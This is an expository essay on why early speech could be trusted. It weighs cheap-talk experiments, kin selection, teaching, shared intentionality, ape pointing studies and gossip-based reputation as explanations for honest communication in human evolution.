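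Farrell replied to Aumann that the order of events matters. If Artemis chose rabbits before she spoke, Aumann's objection is compelling. But if she speaks first, decides afterwards, and thinks Calliope believed her, she expects Calliope to hunt stag. She then does best to keep her promise and hunt stag too, which gives her 9 instead of 8. This reply depends on Artemis expecting Calliope to trust her, and we can't determine from the payoffs alone whether she should.

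Charness (2000) tested this question in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, with students in Barcelona playing for money. One player in each pair marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose. With payoffs proportional to Aumann's, both players chose stag 86% of the time, compared with 17% without messages. The players changed partners between rounds and never knew who their partners were, so fear of losing a partner's trust can't easily explain the result.

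Charness also ran a version with slightly different payoffs in which the sender had to choose before writing the message. Both players chose stag only 38% of the time in this version, compared with 88% when the message came first. Results varied widely between groups, but the drop fits Farrell's reply.

The students in the stag hunt kept their word largely because doing so was worthwhile when the other player believed them, not simply because they felt bound by what they had written. Charness checked this by having others play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only about one in ten of those promises was true, and the receivers mostly didn't believe them.

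The size of the effect depends on the setting. Charness reports an earlier experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players sent messages and stag choices rose only from 19% to 42%. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared cheap talk with letting players see what their opponents did in the previous round. Both improved cooperation and coordination across three games, but which helped more depended on the game. Even so, Aumann's argument seems too pessimistic about people who already trust words a little.

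### More truth than the theory allows

People also sometimes tell the truth when self-interest gives them a reason not to. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006), Cai and Wang tested the theory behind the Sally example in the laboratory. Senders revealed more about the true state than they would in even the most informative equilibrium, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. The players' average earnings were still very close to the theory's predictions. Farrell and Rabin mention a bargaining experiment with a similar result, in which people who could talk reached better deals than purely self-interested bargainers could in theory. They suspect that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie.

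A dislike of lying would explain this. It works like a deviation cost that speakers impose on themselves. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such cases between cheap talk, where lies carry no direct penalty, and situations where speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Cai and Wang instead explained their results with models of people who don't reason perfectly about the game. On that view, some of the extra honesty and some of the extra trust are strategic mistakes.

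We can't learn much from either explanation about how language began, because the participants had spent their lives among people who mostly tell the truth and resent being misled. Their honesty may be a result of whatever made language possible, so we can't assume that the first speakers had it.

### Most talk is not about plans

Dessalles has a different objection. If language were mainly for organizing joint action, people would mostly talk about what they are doing or about to do, they would speak only to those involved, and a small vocabulary would be enough. But most conversation concerns the past. In a set of family conversations that Dessalles analysed, stories alone made up 40% of the topics. People also prefer to talk about unusual events, including ones that don't affect anyone's plans.

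Counting topics may understate the importance of planning. A few words before a hunt could matter more for survival than an evening of stories. A report about the past can also help people coordinate, since "I saw a leopard by the river yesterday" affects where the listener should walk today. In Lewis's game, the sender can have seen the state of the world at any time, provided it still affects what the receiver should do. Dessalles's evidence is therefore stronger against the idea that talk is for making plans than against shared interests in general.

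Another reply is that language began with joint plans and people found other uses for it later. This is plausible, especially if early humans had to find food together, as the psychologist Michael Tomasello believes. The first words could then have acquired their meanings in situations where speakers gained little or nothing by lying. But Dessalles rejects a similar argument about kinship because how language started doesn't explain why it still exists, and the same objection applies here. Once people used words to talk about rivals, debts and absent neighbours, some speakers would have gained by lying, and a shared interest in finding food would no longer have kept them honest.

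A shared interest in coordination also doesn't explain trivial conversation. In Skyrms's example, modest disadvantages to signalling and listening were enough to keep a useful code from starting. A story that doesn't change what the listener does would not justify even a tiny disadvantage, unless the speaker and listener get something else out of the conversation.

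## Did language begin among close relatives?

A mother who tells her child which berries are poisonous may get nothing in return. But the child carries copies of half her genes, and the warning makes the child more likely to survive and pass them on. Natural selection can therefore favour helping relatives even when the helper loses by it, a process called kin selection. If the first speakers talked mainly to their own families, they had a reason to share what they knew and less reason to lie.

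### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 William Hamilton worked out when this kind of help is worthwhile. Let *c* be what the helper loses and *b* what the relative gains, both counted in expected offspring. Let *r* be their relatedness, which is roughly the chance that the relative has inherited a copy of any particular gene of the helper's from a recent shared ancestor. Selection favours helping if

*rb* > *c*.

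Suppose that telling someone about a patch of food lowers the speaker's reproductive success by 1 unit and raises the hearer's by 3. A full sibling has a relatedness of 1/2, so the sibling's gain is worth 1.5 units to the speaker's genes. That is more than the speaker loses, so the speaker should talk. This no longer holds for a first cousin, whose relatedness of 1/8 makes the same gain worth only 0.375 units.

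The same arithmetic applies to lies. If a sibling loses 6 from a lie, half of that loss counts against the liar, so lying is worthwhile only if the liar gains more than 3.

| Listener | Relatedness | Gain to the listener that justifies information costing 1 | Gain to the liar that justifies a lie costing the listener 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, child or full sibling | 1/2 | more than 2 | more than 3 |
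| Half-sibling or grandchild | 1/4 | more than 4 | more than 1.5 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | more than 8 | more than 0.75 |
| Unrelated | 0 | no gain is enough | any gain at all |

In the chimpanzee example, the sender gained 3 and the listener lost 6 when a lie was believed. When the truth was believed, the sender gained 1 and the listener gained 2. Between full siblings, the lie is now worth 3 − 3 = 0 to the sender and the truth is worth 1 + 1 = 2, so honesty is better for the sender. Between first cousins, the lie is worth 2.25 and the truth 1.25, so lying is better again. With these numbers, honesty is better only when relatedness is above 1/4, which restricts it to a very small circle of relatives.

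### Parents and children

Even close relatives sometimes gain by lying to each other. Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that parents and children should be expected to disagree about how to divide the parents' resources. Suppose a piece of meat is worth 4 to an older child and 6 to a younger one, who is a full sibling. The parent, who is equally related to both, does best to feed the younger child. But genetically, a full sibling's gain is worth only half as much to the older child as its own. The younger child's 6 therefore counts as 3, and the older child does better by getting the meat. The older child can gain by pretending to be starving, and the parent can gain by pretending that the meat is finished.

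The two would agree if the meat were worth less than 4 or more than 8 to the younger child. They would also agree about poisonous berries, since neither gains if the child eats one. Kinship therefore protects honesty about some subjects much better than others. It works best for knowledge that a child needs and that takes nothing from the rest of the family.

### Mother tongues

The biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch gave the family explanation its best-known form in 2004, under the name "mother tongues". In *The evolution of language* (2005), he called communication among kin, especially between parents and offspring, a "crucial but neglected" influence on how language evolved.

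The hypothesis starts from Charles Darwin's idea that our ancestors sang before they spoke. Darwin thought they sang mainly to attract mates and challenge rivals, as many birds do. This would explain why humans can learn and imitate complicated sounds, but not why the sounds came to mean anything. Fitch emphasises in *Musical protolanguage* that babies start learning language almost from birth and that girls learn it at least as well as boys. Courtship is a poor explanation for both facts, because traits that evolved for courtship usually appear at sexual maturity and mostly in one sex.

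Fitch proposes that kin selection added the meaning. Human children depend on adults for many years, which gives them a lot of time to learn. Apes, including humans, usually have one baby at a time and few in a lifetime, so each child's survival matters a great deal to its parents' reproductive success. An adult who could put useful knowledge into sounds would help a child while giving up very little, and the child would benefit from listening as early as possible. Mothers, who do most of the caring among apes, would have been the main speakers, but human fathers and uncles also help raise children. Once families had a working set of words, adults could use it with more distant relatives, and later with unrelated people who helped them in return.

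This account fits well with how early children start learning language. The order of events is harder to test, and Fitch admits that the roles of sexual, kin and group selection remain "particularly unclear".

### Teaching as the first use of words

Laland (2016), in *The origins of language in teaching*, agrees with Fitch about kinship but argues that the first words had a narrower use, which was teaching. Early humans used stone tools to butcher carcasses, and they ate foods that were hard to find, extract and prepare. Children had to learn all of this, and adults who taught them well could stop feeding them sooner. Words made the teaching easier and more accurate. Telling a child where to find food takes less effort than walking there, and a child trying to copy a long series of movements learns more if someone says "dig" or "like this" at the right moment. Even a handful of words would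 have been useful, and an adult could show what they meant by pointing or miming.

According to Laland, these lessons would have been honest because a false one wastes the teacher's time and harms a relative. Parents and children might still disagree about how much to teach, for the reasons Trivers gave, but whatever the parent did teach should be true. A pupil can also check many lessons by trying them out, for example by digging where the teacher said there was a root. This safeguard doesn't depend on kinship, and it makes teaching a more promising starting point for language than family conversation in general.

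Laland adds the important condition that early speakers talked only about what they taught. A child who has learned the word for "dig" can use it to send a brother to the wrong place while she digs in the right one. The argument works for lessons but weakens as people find other uses for the words.

Laland also describes an experiment in which people passed on stone toolmaking skills better when they could teach, and particularly when they could talk. Imitation alone brought no improvement. This is good evidence that language helps with teaching, but weaker evidence about why language began, because the participants had been fluent speakers since childhood.

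### Is there enough to teach?

Most animals don't teach, which is a problem for both versions. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki raises this problem in *Sexual selection for syntax and Kin selection for semantics* (2006), drawing on Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's argument that teaching is rarely worthwhile in nature. A young animal can often learn what it needs by watching or by trial and error, in which case its parent gains nothing by teaching it.

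Zawidzki's second objection is that Fitch's singing ancestors probably had no general thoughts to pass on. An animal may know how to open a nut without being able to combine that knowledge freely with what it knows about rivals or rain. The ability to think general thoughts also needs explaining, and kin selection for sharing them can't explain it if there were none to share yet.

Zawidzki tries to repair the hypothesis by appealing to complex rituals. If rituals governed many parts of life, children would have needed a lot of teaching, which adults could have given through sung phrases. As adults taught more tasks this way, the phrases would have become more general, and minds would have evolved to think in a form suited to speech. The proposal is ingenious, but it adds another unusual human habit that needs explaining.

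Laland has a simpler reply to the first objection. In mathematical models he developed with colleagues, teaching evolves only under strict conditions, but these become easier to meet once knowledge accumulates over generations, because no child can work out by trial and error what many generations have discovered. Teaching also evolves more easily between close relatives, and when it is effective and demands little of the teacher. So the first speakers may already have been unusual among animals in how much knowledge they had to pass on. Zawidzki's second objection is weaker against Laland than against Fitch, because "dig here" doesn't require much general thought, but it becomes serious again for stories, plans and gossip.

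### Living with people who aren't relatives

If people first spoke to relatives, it matters how many relatives they lived with. Hill, Walker and colleagues examined 32 present-day foraging societies with 5,067 people in *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure* (2011). The average person lived in a band of about 28 adults, most of them genetically unrelated. Close relatives generally made up less than 10% of a band, according to a blog summary of the full paper. Hill and colleagues concluded that kin selection can't explain the extensive cooperation in these bands, and Dessalles uses their result against kin-based theories of language.

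Dyble, Migliano and colleagues (2021), in *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, measured relatedness directly among foragers in the northern Philippines. The 271 adults they studied, in 15 camps, had an average relatedness of 0.074 to other adults in their camp, a little over half that of first cousins. The average across 34 hunter-gatherer populations was 0.080. The average is 0.34 in meerkats, which raise their young cooperatively, and 0.46 in Damaraland mole-rats.

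At a relatedness of 0.074, if a speaker loses 1 by sharing information with one campmate, the campmate has to gain more than 13.5 for sharing to be worthwhile. A lie that makes the campmate lose 6 is worthwhile if the liar gains as little as 0.45. Low relatedness is a bigger obstacle to honesty than to generosity, because a speaker loses so little by speaking. If the speaker loses only 0.1 by giving a warning, a gain of 1.4 to the listener is enough to justify it. Several people can also hear the same warning, so even if the speaker loses 1, the warning is justified when five campmates each gain 3. This doesn't work for news of a patch of food too small to feed them all.

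Defenders of the kin hypothesis can reply that a mother's relatedness to her child is 1/2 however many unrelated people live around them. The average relatedness across a camp matters for explaining why campmates cooperate, but Fitch and Laland are mainly concerned with talk between adults and young relatives. People also tend to share food with those more closely related to them than the average campmate. *The importance of elders* gives a relatedness of almost 0.2 within the food-sharing groups of two foraging peoples, the Agta and the Mbendjele BaYaka.

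Dyble, Gardner and colleagues (2018) argue in *Inclusive fitness for in-laws* that in-laws also share genetic interests. A man isn't related to his sister's husband, but the couple's future children will be half as closely related to him as his own children would be. When Dyble and colleagues counted such ties in the Agta camps, the average shared interest between adults rose from 0.074 to 0.154. That doubles the gain a liar needs, but only to about 0.9 units for a lie that does the listener 6 units of harm.

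Early humans may also have lived with more kin than foragers do now. Laland assumes that they did two million years ago, when their groups were small. In Popular Archaeology's *Unique social structure of hunter-gatherers explained*, Mark Dyble says that modern foragers live with few relatives because everyone tries to live with as many as possible, which leaves nobody living with many. A different pattern of marriage or movement could have produced camps with a different mix of relatives, though there is little direct evidence either way.

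The reply about mothers and children seems to save the hypothesis as an account of the very first words. But foragers' children don't learn only from their families. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* reports that, among the Agta and BaYaka, siblings and unrelated campmates made up the largest shares of children's company. If early camps were similar, unrelated people would have overheard and used the family's words almost from the start.

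### How adults talk now

Adults don't seem to talk to relatives in a special way. They use the same words and grammar with cousins and colleagues, and rely on the same conventions to work out what a speaker means. Dessalles observes that people willingly talk to strangers, usually to several listeners at once, and make little effort to exclude anyone. If speech had evolved to benefit kin, we might expect speakers to be more careful about who is listening.

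Adults speak to babies in a special style that is slower and higher-pitched, with shorter and simpler words. Laland cites studies in which this style held infants' attention and helped them learn words faster, which fits the idea that adults evolved to teach language to the young. But people also talk this way to babies they aren't related to, so the style depends on the listener's age rather than on kinship.

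Fitch and Laland can reply that they are explaining only how language began, but that leaves its later uses unexplained. Dessalles adds that adults know tens of thousands of words, far more than they would need to pass on useful knowledge to their children.

### Other animals that live with kin

Language is rare in nature, even though kinship is common. *Kinship Without Words* (Layton, 2020) describes several mammals with rich family lives but modest sets of signals. Savanna elephants, which live in families of related females and look after each other's calves, have about ten main types of call. Chacma baboons, whose females stay with their mothers' families for life, have about fourteen. Chimpanzees and bonobos, which join and leave foraging parties as individuals rather than as families, had the largest repertoires of calls and gestures in Layton's comparison.

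Layton suggests that animals need more signals when they are less sure of each other, which is almost the opposite of what the kin hypothesis implies. The comparison covers only a few species, and apes differ from bats and baboons in many other ways. Still, it is hard to argue that close kinship alone pushes animals towards language.

Fitch argues that meaningful speech required learned song as well as a long childhood and few births. Other apes have the long childhood but not the song. Killer whales are harder for his account to explain, because they learn calls, bear single calves years apart, and in some populations stay with their mothers for life. Laland's version explains them better, since whales make no tools and have far fewer techniques to learn. But in that version, humans alone have language because they had so much to teach, and kinship explains only why the teaching could be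 trusted.

### From family to neighbours

Talk within families could have solved the problem of getting started, which Knight's chimpanzees could not overcome. Honest calls could have become common among close relatives before anyone else had a reason to listen, so the words would already have had meanings when outsiders began to use them. But a listener who knows who is speaking can believe her mother and ignore everyone else. Baboons recognise each other's voices, and early humans surely did too, so trust within families would not automatically have spread to neighbours.

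The usual suggestion is that reciprocity took over, and kinship could have made the change gradual. In the earlier example of a lie worth 5, an unrelated speaker had to expect more than five further meetings with the listener before honesty paid. If the lie costs the listener 6, a full sibling needs to expect only two, because half of the listener's loss counts against the liar. A first cousin needs a little over four. Honest talk could therefore have spread outwards from siblings to cousins to regular companions, as long as people kept meeting each other. (Ritual groups whose members treat each other as fictional brothers and sisters are another possible bridge.)

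Reciprocity doesn't need language. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry companions, and Layton reports that past sharing predicted who fed whom eight times better than kinship did. Layton also saw signals that took little effort work between unrelated neighbours in a French village in 1969. Villagers showed goodwill by greeting each other and exchanging jokes, and anyone who doubted a neighbour's friendliness could test it by asking for help with a heavy job.

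But if reciprocity can keep signals that take little effort honest between neighbours, it might have done so from the beginning, without kinship. Laland answers that trade and reputation require people who can already talk about prices, names and past deeds, whereas a parent can use a single word to teach. That is a good reason to put teaching before trade, but it doesn't apply to simpler exchanges like the bats'. Reciprocity also doesn't explain trust between people who expect never to meet again. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions usually believes the answer, although the stranger is neither a relative nor a future partner.

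## Did the wish to help and share come before language?

Most people would say that the stranger who gives the traveller directions, and gets nothing in return, is simply being helpful. Michael Tomasello thinks this helpfulness is older than language and made language possible. If early humans already wanted their companions to know useful things, they had a reason to speak and little reason to lie, so one motive would solve both puzzles about talk.

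Tomasello calls the broader ability shared intentionality, the capacity and motive to form joint goals and attend to things together. Two people have a joint goal if each wants to do something with the other and both know that they both want it. Friends out for a walk together have a joint goal, unlike strangers who happen to be walking the same way. Children seem to understand this early. *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) reviews research in which 18-month-olds tried to bring an adult back when she suddenly stopped taking part in a shared activity, while chimpanzees raised by humans did not.

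### Pointing before talking

Infants begin to point at around 12 months, when they can say very little. Psychologists had long recognised two motives for pointing, requesting something ("Juice!") and sharing an interest in it ("Look!"). In *12- and 18-Month-Olds Point to Provide Information for Others*, Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2006) tested for a third motive, informing someone of something she needed to know.

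In their first experiment, an adult used an object such as a pen or a toy hammer, dropped it without seeming to notice, and then looked around for it. Of the 25 twelve-month-olds, 88% pointed to a dropped object at least once, as did 93% of the 28 eighteen-month-olds. The infants rarely whined or reached as if they wanted the object for themselves. But they might have pointed because a falling object is interesting, or because the adult soon asked where it was.

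The second experiment dealt with both possibilities. For example, the adult punched holes in paper and then lost track of both the hole-puncher and another object she had not been using. If the infants only wanted to comment on the objects, they should have pointed to both equally often. Instead, the 12-month-olds pointed to the one she needed in 24% of trials and to the other in 9%. For the 18-month-olds, the figures were 35% and 10%. About 80% of the points came before the adult asked where anything was. So infants seem to point to help, though not every time they could.

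The sharing motive also seems to be real. In the 2004 experiment *Twelve-month-olds point to share attention and interest*, infants pointed more often over the session if the adult looked back and forth between them and the event and showed some emotion. They pointed less if the adult looked only at the event or responded only to them. They apparently wanted someone to be interested in the event with them.

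These experiments are good evidence that children want to inform and share before they can talk, but weaker evidence about whether that wish evolved before language. Today's infants descend from many generations of people who could talk, and natural selection may have made them eager to communicate because they were going to need language. Tomasello and colleagues themselves treat the order in which children develop these skills as only suggestive of the order in which the skills evolved.

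Pointing is also much safer to believe than speech, because an adult who follows an infant's finger can see within a second whether the hole-puncher is there. And the infants lost nothing by helping, so we would learn more about honesty from an experiment in which the infant wanted to keep the hole-puncher.

### Apes and helpful pointing

Psychologists use the object-choice task to test whether apes understand that someone is pointing to help them. An experimenter hides food in one of several containers and points to the right one, and the ape may open only one. Apes readily look where a person is looking or pointing in other situations, but in this task they usually do little better than chance. Dogs do much better, perhaps because people have bred them to cooperate.

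Hare and Tomasello (2004), in *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, compared how chimpanzees responded to a helpful human and to a competitor. The chimpanzees failed to find the food when the helper pointed to it. The same chimpanzees knew where to look when the competitor tried and failed to reach the right container, although the outstretched arm looked much the same. One interpretation is that chimpanzees understand someone who is trying to get food, but don't expect anyone to tell them where it is.

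But the competitor wasn't trying to communicate, so the chimpanzees might have had trouble with communication in general. Herrmann and Tomasello (2006), in *Apes' and children's understanding of cooperative and competitive motives*, therefore had humans communicate in both conditions. One experimenter gave each ape some food, and later pointed to the right cup in a friendly way. Another kept taking food away, and later held out a palm towards the right cup and told the ape not to take it. The ten chimpanzees and two bonobos chose correctly 56% of the time after the friendly point, not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. After the prohibition they chose correctly 69% of the time.

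The same experiment complicates a simple contrast between apes and humans. Children of 18 months did what the apes did, and only the 24-month-olds found the friendly point easier to use. Yet infants point helpfully themselves at 12 months, and in other versions of the task, children have succeeded before they could talk. Two of the apes also chose correctly nine times out of ten after the friendly point.

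MacLean and Hare (2015), in *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures*, found the reverse pattern in the same two species. So the apes' difficulty with helpful gestures seems to depend on the setting, and perhaps on what they have learned to expect from people. But the difficulty doesn't necessarily disappear when another ape does the pointing. In *When apes point the finger*, apes made no use of such pointing.

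### Snakes, spiders and hidden food

Apes may inform each other in ways that the object-choice task misses. Crockford, Wittig and colleagues, in *Wild chimpanzees inform ignorant group members of danger* (2012), put model vipers in the path of chimpanzees in Uganda's Budongo Forest. These vipers may stay in one place for weeks, so a warning is valuable. The researchers observed 33 chimpanzees, according to the Max Planck Society, and heard more alarm calls when the caller was with others who had neither seen the snake nor been there for earlier calls.

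A chimpanzee that hasn't noticed a snake is also more likely to walk towards it, and the caller may be reacting to that. Experienced callers may have seen such walks end in a bite. Taylor, Adue and colleagues (2024), in *The motivation to inform others*, tried to remove the effect of experience by using a large mechanical spider unlike anything in the forest. Nine males first saw it alone. The second time, five had company and four were alone again. Calling became less common among the males who were alone and more common among those with company, but the difference was not statistically significant. The males with company did look at the spider for about twice as long, which could have drawn the others' attention to it.

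This is weak evidence because so few animals were tested. None of the companions had seen the spider before, so the males might have responded to having company rather than to what their companions knew. Taylor and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a moving model snake, in which chimpanzees called as much alone as in company. But the presence of close social partners did affect their calling, which suggests that chimpanzees may care *whom* they are warning.

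Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested three captive male bonobos in a more controlled setting. Each bonobo watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A human partner either watched through a window or had a screen in the way, then waited ten seconds before choosing a cup. If the partner found the food, the bonobo got it. Over 24 trials of each kind, the bonobos pointed more quickly when the partner hadn't seen the hiding, and the odds that they would point were more than three times as high.

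Three bonobos is a small sample, and Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of them showed the effect. The bonobos could also have simply learned when pointing was worthwhile, without thinking about what their partner knew. They had learned in practice trials that a partner who saw the food being hidden would find it without help. Tauzin (2025) points out in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* that when the partner hadn't seen the food being hidden, staying still brought a reward only a third of the time.

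Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, illustrate a related point with a prisoner in a dungeon whose key lies outside the window. The prisoner would bang on the glass and point to the key for any passer-by, without knowing what that person knew. They suggest testing whether bonobos expect an ignorant partner to look for information, or are surprised when that partner makes an unlikely correct guess.

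This dispute is about what bonobos understand, but honesty depends more on their motives. The bonobos pointed to food they would eat, so they were making requests, however well they understood the partner. A snake alarm is closer to the infant's helpful pointing, because the caller already knows where the snake is. Apes therefore seem to have some of the ability to inform others, and perhaps a little of the motive, in a narrow range of situations.

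### Why would anyone want to help?

Even if our ancestors were helpful before they could talk, we need to explain why. Hunger makes an animal eat, but hunger evolved because animals that ate left more offspring. Similarly, a wish to help may make a person give a warning, but it doesn't explain why people with that wish left more offspring than people without it. In a population of helpful speakers and trusting listeners, someone with no such wish could lie and prosper, as the liars did among Knight's chimpanzees. Knight (2000), in *The Evolution of Cooperative Communication*, calls "Why cooperate?" the key question for modern Darwinism, and we still have to answer it if we say that people talk honestly because they are cooperative.

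Tomasello's reply is the interdependence hypothesis. According to Tomasello and colleagues, the climate became cooler and drier about two million years ago, and early humans faced more competition for plant foods. They may have turned to scavenging large carcasses, which took several individuals because other carnivores wanted the meat. Later, perhaps by 800,000 years ago, they were hunting and gathering together and could no longer survive by foraging on their own. Each then had a selfish reason to keep potential partners alive and well.

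This reason has the same form as Hamilton's rule for relatives. Helping a partner is worthwhile if

*sB* > *C*,

where the helper's stake in the partner, *s*, takes the place of relatedness, and *B* and *C* are again the partner's gain and the helper's loss. In the example given by Tomasello and colleagues, if a partner's survival would bring me enough food to raise 1.3 more offspring, it is worth giving up 1.2 offspring to save her. She doesn't have to return the favour. She only has to go on foraging with me, which benefits her too.

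In the earlier chimpanzee example, honesty was better for the sender only when relatedness was above 1/4. A stake in the other person must also be above 1/4, but unrelated people can have one that large. Two hunters who would both go hungry without each other might have a larger stake in each other than siblings do.

Interdependence is a good explanation for honest talk about food and danger, but a poor one for honest talk about rivals and lovers. If a lie leaves a sister with fewer offspring, the liar loses too, however it happens. A hunting partner matters to the liar only for hunting, so the liar loses by sending him towards a leopard, but may lose nothing by a lie that deprives him of a mate and leaves him fit to hunt. The liar's stake in his partner also shrinks if partners are easy to replace.

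People can still free-ride when several of them depend on the same hunter, since each would rather someone else took the trouble to help. Tomasello and colleagues admit this, but reply that relatives face the same temptation and that a stake in the hunter's welfare still gives each person a reason to help. The problem doesn't arise in a pair, because nobody else is there to give the warning.

### Were early humans really so dependent on each other?

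The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing children with apes. In one experiment, two chimpanzees had to pull a rope together to bring food within reach. They often succeeded if the food was in two piles. If it was in a single pile, the dominant animal tended to take everything, and the other stopped cooperating. Three-year-old children worked together readily in both cases. Other three-year-olds shared rewards more equally after earning them together than after working separately, side by side, so they were helpful even when it left them with less.

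Another experiment turned the stag hunt into a task for pairs of chimpanzees. Each had a modest food, then saw a better one that took two animals to get. Leaving meant losing the modest food. When a partner was present, the chimpanzees went for the better food 90% of the time, almost always without signalling to the partner or checking what it was doing. Tomasello and colleagues think wild chimpanzees can hunt this way because a failed monkey hunt only delays a trip to a fig tree. Early humans had more to lose if a partner didn't turn up, so they needed to agree on a plan first.

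These comparisons fit the hypothesis, but they can't date the change or show that foraging caused it. Present-day foragers don't help much, because much of their foraging is only loosely collaborative. Tomasello and colleagues attribute this to projectile weapons, which let one person kill prey that once took a group. That may be right, but it means we can't observe the way of life the hypothesis depends on.

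Another problem is that helpful communication appears at 12 months, many years before a child can forage well, which is odd if it evolved for foraging partners. Sarah Hrdy and Kristen Hawkes offer a different explanation, based on the fact that human mothers get help with childcare. Infants who engaged well with several adults would have received more care. In *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) try to combine the two accounts. They accept that shared childcare is needed to explain why infants' skills appear so early.

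The combined account fits the pointing experiments better, but it makes the helpfulness look less selfless. Infants who pointed out lost objects might have received more care from grateful adults, even if they weren't thinking of a reward. Shared childcare also doesn't guarantee honesty. Infants who compete for adults' attention can gain by exaggerating their needs, much as hungry chicks do.

### Why don't wild apes point?

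Dessalles objects that if it had been worthwhile for chimpanzees to point things out to each other, they would have evolved to do it, at least as an automatic habit. They already take their audience into account when they give alarm calls, so the task doesn't seem beyond them. They have also had enough time. Dessalles cites observations and simulations in which natural selection produced changes within a few dozen generations once a trait was advantageous.

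Captive chimpanzees often point. According to the University of Sussex's *Chimpanzees*, 50% to 60% of those in institutions point, and they don't point to things out of reach when nobody is there to see. Wild chimpanzees very rarely point. The difference can't be in their arms or genes. A captive chimpanzee lives among people who may fetch what it points to, whereas a wild one that points to ripe fruit is likely to lose some of it.

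Tomasello can therefore accept that pointing wasn't worthwhile for wild apes, since he hypothesizes that it became worthwhile only when our ancestors had to forage together. Dessalles similarly suggests that chimpanzees lack the trust such signals require because their social world is too competitive. The objection works best against anyone who treats shared intentionality as a lucky accident that needs no explanation. Dessalles says that such an account has to explain two things instead of one: why shared intentionality evolved only in our ancestors, and why language followed from it.

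The interdependence hypothesis at least offers an answer to the first. But wolves also hunt together, and they have no language. A defender could say that wolves lack an ape's intelligence and apes lack a wolf's dependence on partners, so only our ancestors had both. *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos* describes an attempt to test part of this idea with model snakes, which compared the interdependence hypothesis with the view that animals cooperate better when they are more tolerant of each other. Chimpanzees and bonobos differed in how efficiently they passed on warnings about the snakes but not in their social understanding. This is some reason to think a species can become more informative without becoming cleverer.

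Interdependence explains the sharing motive less well. A hunter gains by telling a partner where the deer are, but an infant who points to a passing dog tells the adult nothing useful. Much of adult conversation isn't useful in this way either. Sharing an interest in something may help people form bonds that matter later, when they need partners, but then the benefit comes from the bond rather than the information.

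### Partners and strangers

The interdependence hypothesis also has to account for people who want a partner's help but would rather not do their share. Tomasello and colleagues argue that this was a minor problem in groups of two or three, where everyone was needed and anyone could see who was lagging. Cheats would also have had trouble finding new partners. In the second step of the hypothesis, modern humans faced competition from other groups and came to depend on their whole group rather than on a few companions. But a speaker in a larger group has less of a stake in any one listener.

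The stranger who gives honest directions may have no stake in the traveller's welfare. One possible explanation, which Tomasello and colleagues describe as a rival theory, is that people evolved to be helpful in small groups of relatives and familiar companions, and still behave that way among strangers. But a traveller who relies on this honesty can still meet someone who has learned to profit from trust.

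Choosing partners well requires knowing how they have behaved. Tomasello and colleagues say that nobody can fake being a good collaborator in front of partners and observers. But someone who missed a hunt has to ask the people who were there, and they may have their own reasons to praise one hunter and blame another.

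## Can gossip keep speakers honest, and what keeps gossip honest?

In *Grooming, Gossip and the Evolution of Language* (1996), the anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed that language evolved largely for gossip. Monkeys and apes maintain their alliances by grooming each other's fur. Dunbar argued that as human groups grew, people no longer had time to groom everyone they depended on. Talk was a more efficient substitute, because a speaker can "groom" several listeners at once and keep both hands free. The sounds may have meant little at first, but people later used them to exchange news about each other, so that someone who had missed a hunt could find out who had done their share.

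Gossip might answer Knight's objection that a liar can always move on to new victims. In the earlier example, a liar gained 5 from each of thirty people, or 150 in all. If the first victim warns the other twenty-nine, the liar gets only 5. The lost 145 is a large deviation cost, and imposing it takes only a little talk. But the warning is also only words, so the other twenty-nine need a reason to believe it.

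### How much talk is about people?

In 1997 Dunbar and two colleagues listened in on 45 conversations and noted the topic every 30 seconds. People talked about social matters about two thirds of the time. Szala, Wacewicz and colleagues (2025), in *How much conversation content is actually social*, point out several weaknesses in this count. Students in two university cafeterias held more than three quarters of the conversations, and a single eavesdropper at each site classified the topics on the spot.

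Szala and colleagues, who include Dunbar, did a new count using recordings of 535 informal conversations in Polish. Two people independently classified each line, and about 85% of the content was social. However, the researchers dropped the 29% of lines on which the two disagreed, and they counted almost any remark about a person as social, including "the Pope wears white". In a pilot study that left out people's accounts of their own experiences, the share was only 50.9%.

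If gossip keeps people honest, the talk that matters most is about acquaintances who aren't there. In the Polish conversations, such talk came second to talk about the people present. In the 1997 conversations, people rarely criticised anyone. The counts fit Dunbar's view that people mainly talk about each other, but they aren't evidence that people spend much time exposing cheats. Gossip could still keep people honest, because those who fear it may behave well enough to give others little to criticise.

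### Help from third parties

Gossip can support cooperation through indirect reciprocity, in which people help others because a good reputation brings them help from third parties. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out how widely reputations must be known for this to work.

Suppose that helping takes *c* from the helper and gives *b* to the other person. Everyone helps unless they know that the other person is someone who refuses to help, and the probability that they know a person's reputation is *q*. Over one chance to give and one to receive, a reliable helper gets *b* − *c*. Someone who never helps loses nothing, but receives *b* only from people who don't know about it, which comes to (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Helping is better if

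*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

If helping costs 1 and brings 4, people must know each other's reputations more than a quarter of the time.

Gossip makes this easier. Suppose a villager has only a 5% chance of having seen how a particular neighbour treats others. If five friends each have the same chance, independently, and all six share what they saw, the probability that at least one of them has seen how the neighbour behaves is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, which is just enough.

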